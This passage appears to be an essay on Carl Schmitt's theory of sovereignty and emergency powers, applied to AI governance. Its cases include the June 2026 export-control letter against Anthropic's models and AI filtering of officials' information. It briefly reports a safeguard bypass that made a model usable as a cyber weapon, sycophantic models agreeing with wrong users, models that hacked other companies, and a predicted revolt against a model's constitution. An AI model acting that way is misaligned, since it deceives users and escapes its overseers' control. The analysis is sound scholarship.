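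Schmitt expected such proposals. He wrote that time limits, mutual controls and lists of permitted powers would make the question of sovereignty less important but not eliminate it. His argument is strongest when an attack kills most of the legislature, or when a president loses the vote and carries on anyway. Someone will then decide what happens, and the voting rule works only if someone enforces it.

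That is true, but Schmitt's sovereign cannot enforce his own decisions either. He needs soldiers and officials to obey him, and the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that he can suspend the law successfully only with the support of a large and powerful part of society. If officers will obey a man because he is president, they can also stop obeying his emergency orders because his emergency powers have expired. Neither outcome is certain. A more practical weakness of Ackerman's scheme is that 21 members could end emergency powers in the middle of a real civil war. This is a reason to argue about the percentages or to leave the government adequate ordinary powers, but it does not show that one person must hold all the power.

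### What if nobody can suspend the law?

In many democracies, no person or institution could actually suspend all the law. Kaiser notes that West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, has no equivalent of Article 48. Such countries may be badly prepared for a catastrophe, but they have legal orders, so a legal order can exist without a sovereign of Schmitt's kind.

One defence of Schmitt is that he was writing about legitimacy: a legal order can exist without a sovereign, but it loses its claim to obedience once nobody can guarantee normal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests he must have meant something like this. But courts, police forces and local governments can keep conditions normal together, and Schmitt gives no good reason why a single guarantor would make the law more legitimate.

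The other is to say that in a democracy the people are sovereign, because they hold the constituent power, the power to found a constitution. That may be true, but a whole people cannot decide overnight whether a riot has become an insurrection. Someone else has to judge that, and a democratic constitution can make whoever does answerable to others. So holding the constituent power does not make the people the decider that Schmitt's argument requires.

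### From power to right

The ability to suspend all the law does not give someone the right to do so. Schmitt knew this. He repeated Rousseau's remark that a robber's pistol is also a form of power, and he called the connection between actual power and the highest legal power the fundamental problem of sovereignty. His solution, that the state suspends the law by its right of self-preservation, is weak because even if states have such a right, it does not automatically belong to whoever claims to be saving the state. If the ability to suspend the law is enough to make someone sovereign, a general who carries out a successful coup is as much a sovereign as an elected president.

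The best defence comes from Hobbes: nobody can enjoy legal rights in chaos, so people owe obedience to whoever protects them from it. This gives them a reason to obey someone who is restoring order, but it doesn't permit him to suspend every law when suspending two would do. It also doesn't support a ruler who caused the disorder himself, as Prussia's lawyer accused Papen's government of doing in 1932.

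Jacques (2016), in *Law, Decision, Necessity*, defends Schmitt against the charge that his sovereign decides arbitrarily. She argues that if necessity dictated what the sovereign did, he would have nothing to decide. He therefore cannot plead that he had no choice, and has to take responsibility for the legal order he is trying to secure. But the sovereign takes on this responsibility unilaterally, and Jacques distinguishes it from being accountable to anyone, so a sovereign who accepts it may still have no right to rule.

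### Which state of exception?

Kaiser argues that Schmitt never had a single theory of the state of exception. She finds five positions:

- In *Dictatorship* (1921) he warned against a broad reading of Article 48.
- In *Political Theology* (1922) he made the exception a suspension of the entire legal order.
- In 1924, as a constitutional lawyer, he argued that the president could override more of the constitution than the listed rights.
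- Under Hitler he stopped objecting to sovereign dictatorship.
- In 1958 he remarked that the time of the state of exception was past, though he privately admired the emergency article in France's new constitution.

Schmitt's 1922 position was unusual. German lawyers at the time used "state of exception" as a technical term for emergency powers that the constitution itself granted. The idea came from the French state of siege and reached Germany through Prussia. A state of exception allowed the executive to take special measures and suspend certain rights while most of the law stayed in force. Kaiser compares it to the restrictions on movement and assembly during the Covid pandemic. She uses a country after a nuclear attack as an example of the condition Schmitt described in 1922.

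Schmitt partly admitted the change. He wrote at the start that he did not mean just any emergency decree or state of siege. But a few pages later he wrote that the president declares "the exception" under Article 48, using a power that the constitution granted and the Reichstag could check. He justified this by claiming that the content of the power was unlimited, but two years later, in his lecture on Article 48, he set limits to that power himself.

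Schmitt's conclusion that no rule can govern the decision follows only if no rule can apply, as in the total exception he described in 1922. In an ordinary state of emergency, judges can still hear cases and parliament can still vote, so the law can regulate who declares the emergency, who acts in it and when it ends. The argument therefore does not justify a president's claim to unlimited power in response to a riot, an epidemic or a budget crisis.

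Even the total exception causes difficulties for Schmitt. He insisted that it was not anarchy, because the state remains while the law recedes. But a state can act only if its officers know their rank and its officials know whose orders count, and they know this because of rules. If those rules still work, the suspension of law is not total, and if they have collapsed, nobody has to carry out the sovereign's decision.

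## Why do writers on AI governance cite Schmitt?

Schmitt's definition gives writers on AI a short way to ask who has final authority when the rules don't cover a situation. The definition reached them largely through a debate about terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States held suspects without charge at Guantánamo Bay, and political theorists went back to Schmitt to explain what had happened to the law there. One of the most influential was the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, whose *State of Exception* appeared in English in 2005.

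Agamben argued that the state of exception had become a normal technique of government, even in democracies. In his view, governments now ruled through measures that were not statutes but had the same force, instead of declaring an emergency, dealing with it and ending it. He wrote this as "force of law" with the word "law" crossed out.

This greatly changes Schmitt's theory, in which the exception is supposed to end. Agamben took the idea of a permanent exception from Walter Benjamin, a German critic of Schmitt's generation, who wrote in 1940 that for the oppressed the state of emergency is the rule.

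*The Captured Exception*, a 2026 essay on AI and state power, cites figures in support of Agamben. By the autumn of 2025, American presidents had declared 77 national emergencies under the main sanctions law, and 46 were still in force. The oldest dates from the hostage-taking in Tehran in November 1979. These figures show that emergencies seldom end, but not that the law has been suspended since 1979. Most of these emergencies support sanctions against particular foreign governments, groups and people, while courts and legislatures work as usual.

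Some writers cite Schmitt only for his famous sentence. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) give him one paragraph, between the political theorist David Held and Antonio Gramsci. There they ask who may override an AI system in a high-stakes decision. They then model a country's AI sovereignty as a weighted sum of its data, computing power, AI models and cultural norms. This model does not depend on Schmitt's ideas, and it contradicts his view that sovereignty cannot come in degrees.

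### The licence letter of June 2026

*The Captured Exception* makes much fuller use of Schmitt. It is about a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, an American AI company. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a system to the public as Fable 5, with safeguards, and to vetted partners as Mythos 5, without them. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department.

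The letter, signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any export or transfer of either model to any foreign person, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that it was switching off both models for everyone.

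Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China. This letter cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that covers exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

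Both grounds looked strained. Someone who uses a model over the internet sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as releasing the technology. Commerce had itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more generous in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), finding the legal framework "facially plausible" but calling the letter standardless.

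The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find, and denied that it had refused to fix anything.

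On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order. Three days later Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. On 30 June, eighteen days after the controls began, he withdrew them for both models, citing his officials' evaluation of the models' current risks, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports.

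### A decision on the exception?

Ten days before the letter, the president had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models and stated that it created no mandatory licence. *The Captured Exception* treats that order as Schmitt's norm and the letter as his exception. On this reading, the government declined to write a general rule so that it would remain free to act against one firm and leave alone a rival with a comparable model.

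Schmitt's own distinction between delegated and sovereign dictatorship gives a different result. Commerce's power appears delegated in its source, its aim and what could end it. The authority came from an act of Congress. Its stated aim was to keep a dangerous capability from foreign intelligence services, which leaves the constitution as it was. Commerce ended the controls itself, but Congress could have ended them by changing the statute.

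The letter also did not suspend any law. A president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, so the export law remained in force after the disclaimer of 2 June. If Commerce read that law too broadly, it acted illegally, but it did not decide on an exception. An official who exceeds a statute still claims to be following it, and a court can hold him to that claim.

The essay answers the objection that this was ordinary administrative discretion by arguing that a delegation can be so vague, and so hard to challenge, that it amounts to sovereign power. The 2018 statute exempts these decisions from ordinary judicial review, and Anthropic had no published standard for what would satisfy the government. The essay predicted that any return of the models would be "a pardon rather than an acquittal". This was accurate, since Commerce lifted the controls on its own assessment.

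Schmitt's 1924 warning about Article 48 supports this reply better than his famous definition of sovereignty does. A power can start as a delegation and grow because no statute has set its limits.

But the essay overstates how far this one had grown. It says the letter gave no reason for the restriction, but Reuters obtained the letter and reported that Lutnick had cited possible use by foreign military intelligence (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). He did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The essay also says there was nowhere to contest the order, but Legion could still argue in court that Commerce had exceeded its statute. The real difficulty was time, as it had been for Prussia's ministers in 1932. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, but by then it had kept the models from the public for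 most of June.

The gap in the law was also the reverse of the one Schmitt described. He argued that legal rules cannot settle who decides in an emergency. The export statute made clear who decides but contained very little about what the decision should be. Legislators can fix this. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process. Anthropic accepted in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it does so under a fair and transparent statute. In July, House members proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

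The essay's best criticisms don't depend on Schmitt. They are that the government singled out one company, kept its evidence secret, demanded something impossible and contradicted its announced policy. The essay takes these tests from Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher who listed the ways a ruler can fail to make law at all. It needs Schmitt only for the claim that the government left the rule unwritten *in order to* keep its power to decide on the exception, and the evidence for that is thin. The same events are also consistent with an administration that disliked regulation and then became alarmed.

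### Deciding on what others select

Whoever decides whether there is an emergency usually learns of it from someone else. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that AI systems could reduce this power to decide to a formality. Niu distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process the information on which a decision rests. Chinese emperors had *auctoritas* but could never read every report from their territory.

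After the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century, the Tang emperors needed to send military orders faster than the civil service could carry them, so they used palace eunuchs. The eunuchs gradually gained authority to put some reports forward and hold others back. The emperor still made every final decision, but they determined which problems he treated as urgent.

Niu compares a known fault in language models with an older story about honesty. Zhao Gao, chief minister of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer to court and called it a horse, then prosecuted the officials who said it was a deer. Afterwards nobody dared to correct him, and the emperor lost his source of reliable reports. Language models can learn to agree with users who are wrong, because developers train them partly on human ratings and people tend to rate agreement highly.

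Governments now use AI to rank documents, summarise evidence and draft recommendations. Approving a polished draft takes much less work than reconstructing the record behind it, so an official may sign whatever draft arrives. In Schmitt's terms, the official would still decide on the exception, but only among the events that the software had marked as possible emergencies.

Niu also compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds that those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu takes this as consistent with governments absorbing failures out of public sight. But capable governments may simply have fewer failures, and Niu offers the comparison only as a test of plausibility. The Chinese cases are better evidence because they show the mechanism at work.

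Schmitt recognized this problem in a dialogue of 1954, where he argued that even an absolute ruler depends on reports and advice, so an antechamber of indirect influence forms in front of every holder of power. This makes it hard to identify who decides, which is a difficulty for his definition of sovereignty. Niu's argument rests on principal–agent theory, the study of how people control those who act for them, and doesn't need Schmitt's definition. It leads to two practical remedies: letting officials see what a system left out, and giving them a set procedure for challenging its drafts.

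The best example of an argument that does depend on Schmitt is Bates (2020), *The political theology of entropy*. Bates reads the sovereign as the part of a political system that lets it adapt when a crisis is beyond its normal institutions. He compares this to the body's fight-or-flight response, which disrupts ordinary functions to keep the organism alive. He fears that automation will remove this capacity, because predictive software treats every deviation as new data and updates itself, so nobody has to stop and decide. Schmitt had complained in 1922 that people had come to imagine the state this way, as a machine that "now runs by itself."

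A state that ran by itself would be cause for alarm only if, as Schmitt held, no rule can foresee the worst emergencies. His premise is plausible, and it is a good reason to keep people able to interrupt automated government, but not to leave that power with one person.

### Emergencies that outlast the crisis

Rozenshtein (2025) had made a related case eight months before the letter, arguing in a lecture published as *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI would concentrate power in the American presidency. The part on emergency powers does not rely on Schmitt. Presidents draw these powers from the constitution and from statutes, and courts usually defer to them, with exceptions such as the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. In Rozenshtein's view, though, the main limit on these powers has been that emergencies were rare and temporary.

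AI could remove that limit by making attacks cheaper and more frequent. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign power using AI to attack the electricity grid, banks or water supply. Within hours the president invokes emergency laws, and AI systems begin to monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions. The attack ends after two days, but the monitoring stays in place for the next one. The president's AI systems might eventually assess the threats and determine what counts as an emergency.

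Rozenshtein says emergencies used to end, but he also counts more than forty that are still in force. Declared emergencies had therefore stopped being self-limiting well before AI. The remaining limit on what a president could do with them must have been the number of people needed to watch, sift and enforce. AI could plausibly remove that limit.

Rozenshtein thinks AI will let a president control a bureaucracy that no president could manage before, while Niu thinks similar technology will make the person at the top lose control to whatever filters the information. A president will probably gain power if he or she can set the system's criteria and check its results. A president who can do neither may just be approving what the system selects.

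The June letter suggests that a president may not need an emergency. An earlier export-control statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force for seventeen years by renewing a national emergency. Congress made the power permanent in 2018. The Commerce Department could therefore act against Anthropic in one evening under ordinary law.

### Companies that write constitutions

Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a published document it calls a constitution. Van Gerven Oei argues in *AI and Constitutive Power* (Naked Punch, 2026) that writing such a document is an act of sovereignty. The argument starts from Benjamin's claim that founding a legal order is an act of violence which that order can justify only afterwards. Agamben, drawing on Schmitt, treated sovereignty as the capacity to establish or suspend a constitutional order. Van Gerven Oei concludes that Anthropic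 has exercised sovereign power over its model, and that nothing in the document could stop a capable enough model from revolting against it.

The comparison with founding a state is loose. Sieyès and Schmitt attributed constituent power to a people that would then live under the constitution it made. Anthropic writes rules for a product under American law. It is not sovereign in Schmitt's sense, because it has to switch off its best models when it receives a letter from the commerce secretary.

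The prediction of revolt has a different weakness. A state's constitution governs people who already have aims, whereas Anthropic uses its document in training to shape the model's aims. Whether this works depends on the training methods, which Benjamin's theory of law doesn't cover. Van Gerven Oei points to incidents in the summer of 2026 in which models from OpenAI and Meta hacked into other companies. These incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of their models, but not that a model trained on a constitution will come to reject it.

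Schmitt's theory bears more directly on who decides where Claude's constitution applies. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, points out that the constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the Department of Defense. Anthropic both wrote the rule and chose which models to exempt. *The Enlightened Absolutists* objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it at any time, with no outside check. The essay looks for remedies in the history of constitutional limits on rulers, from Polybius to Madison. Ackerman's proposal for emergencies suggests requiring someone outside the company to approve each exemption, and to approve it again after a fixed time.
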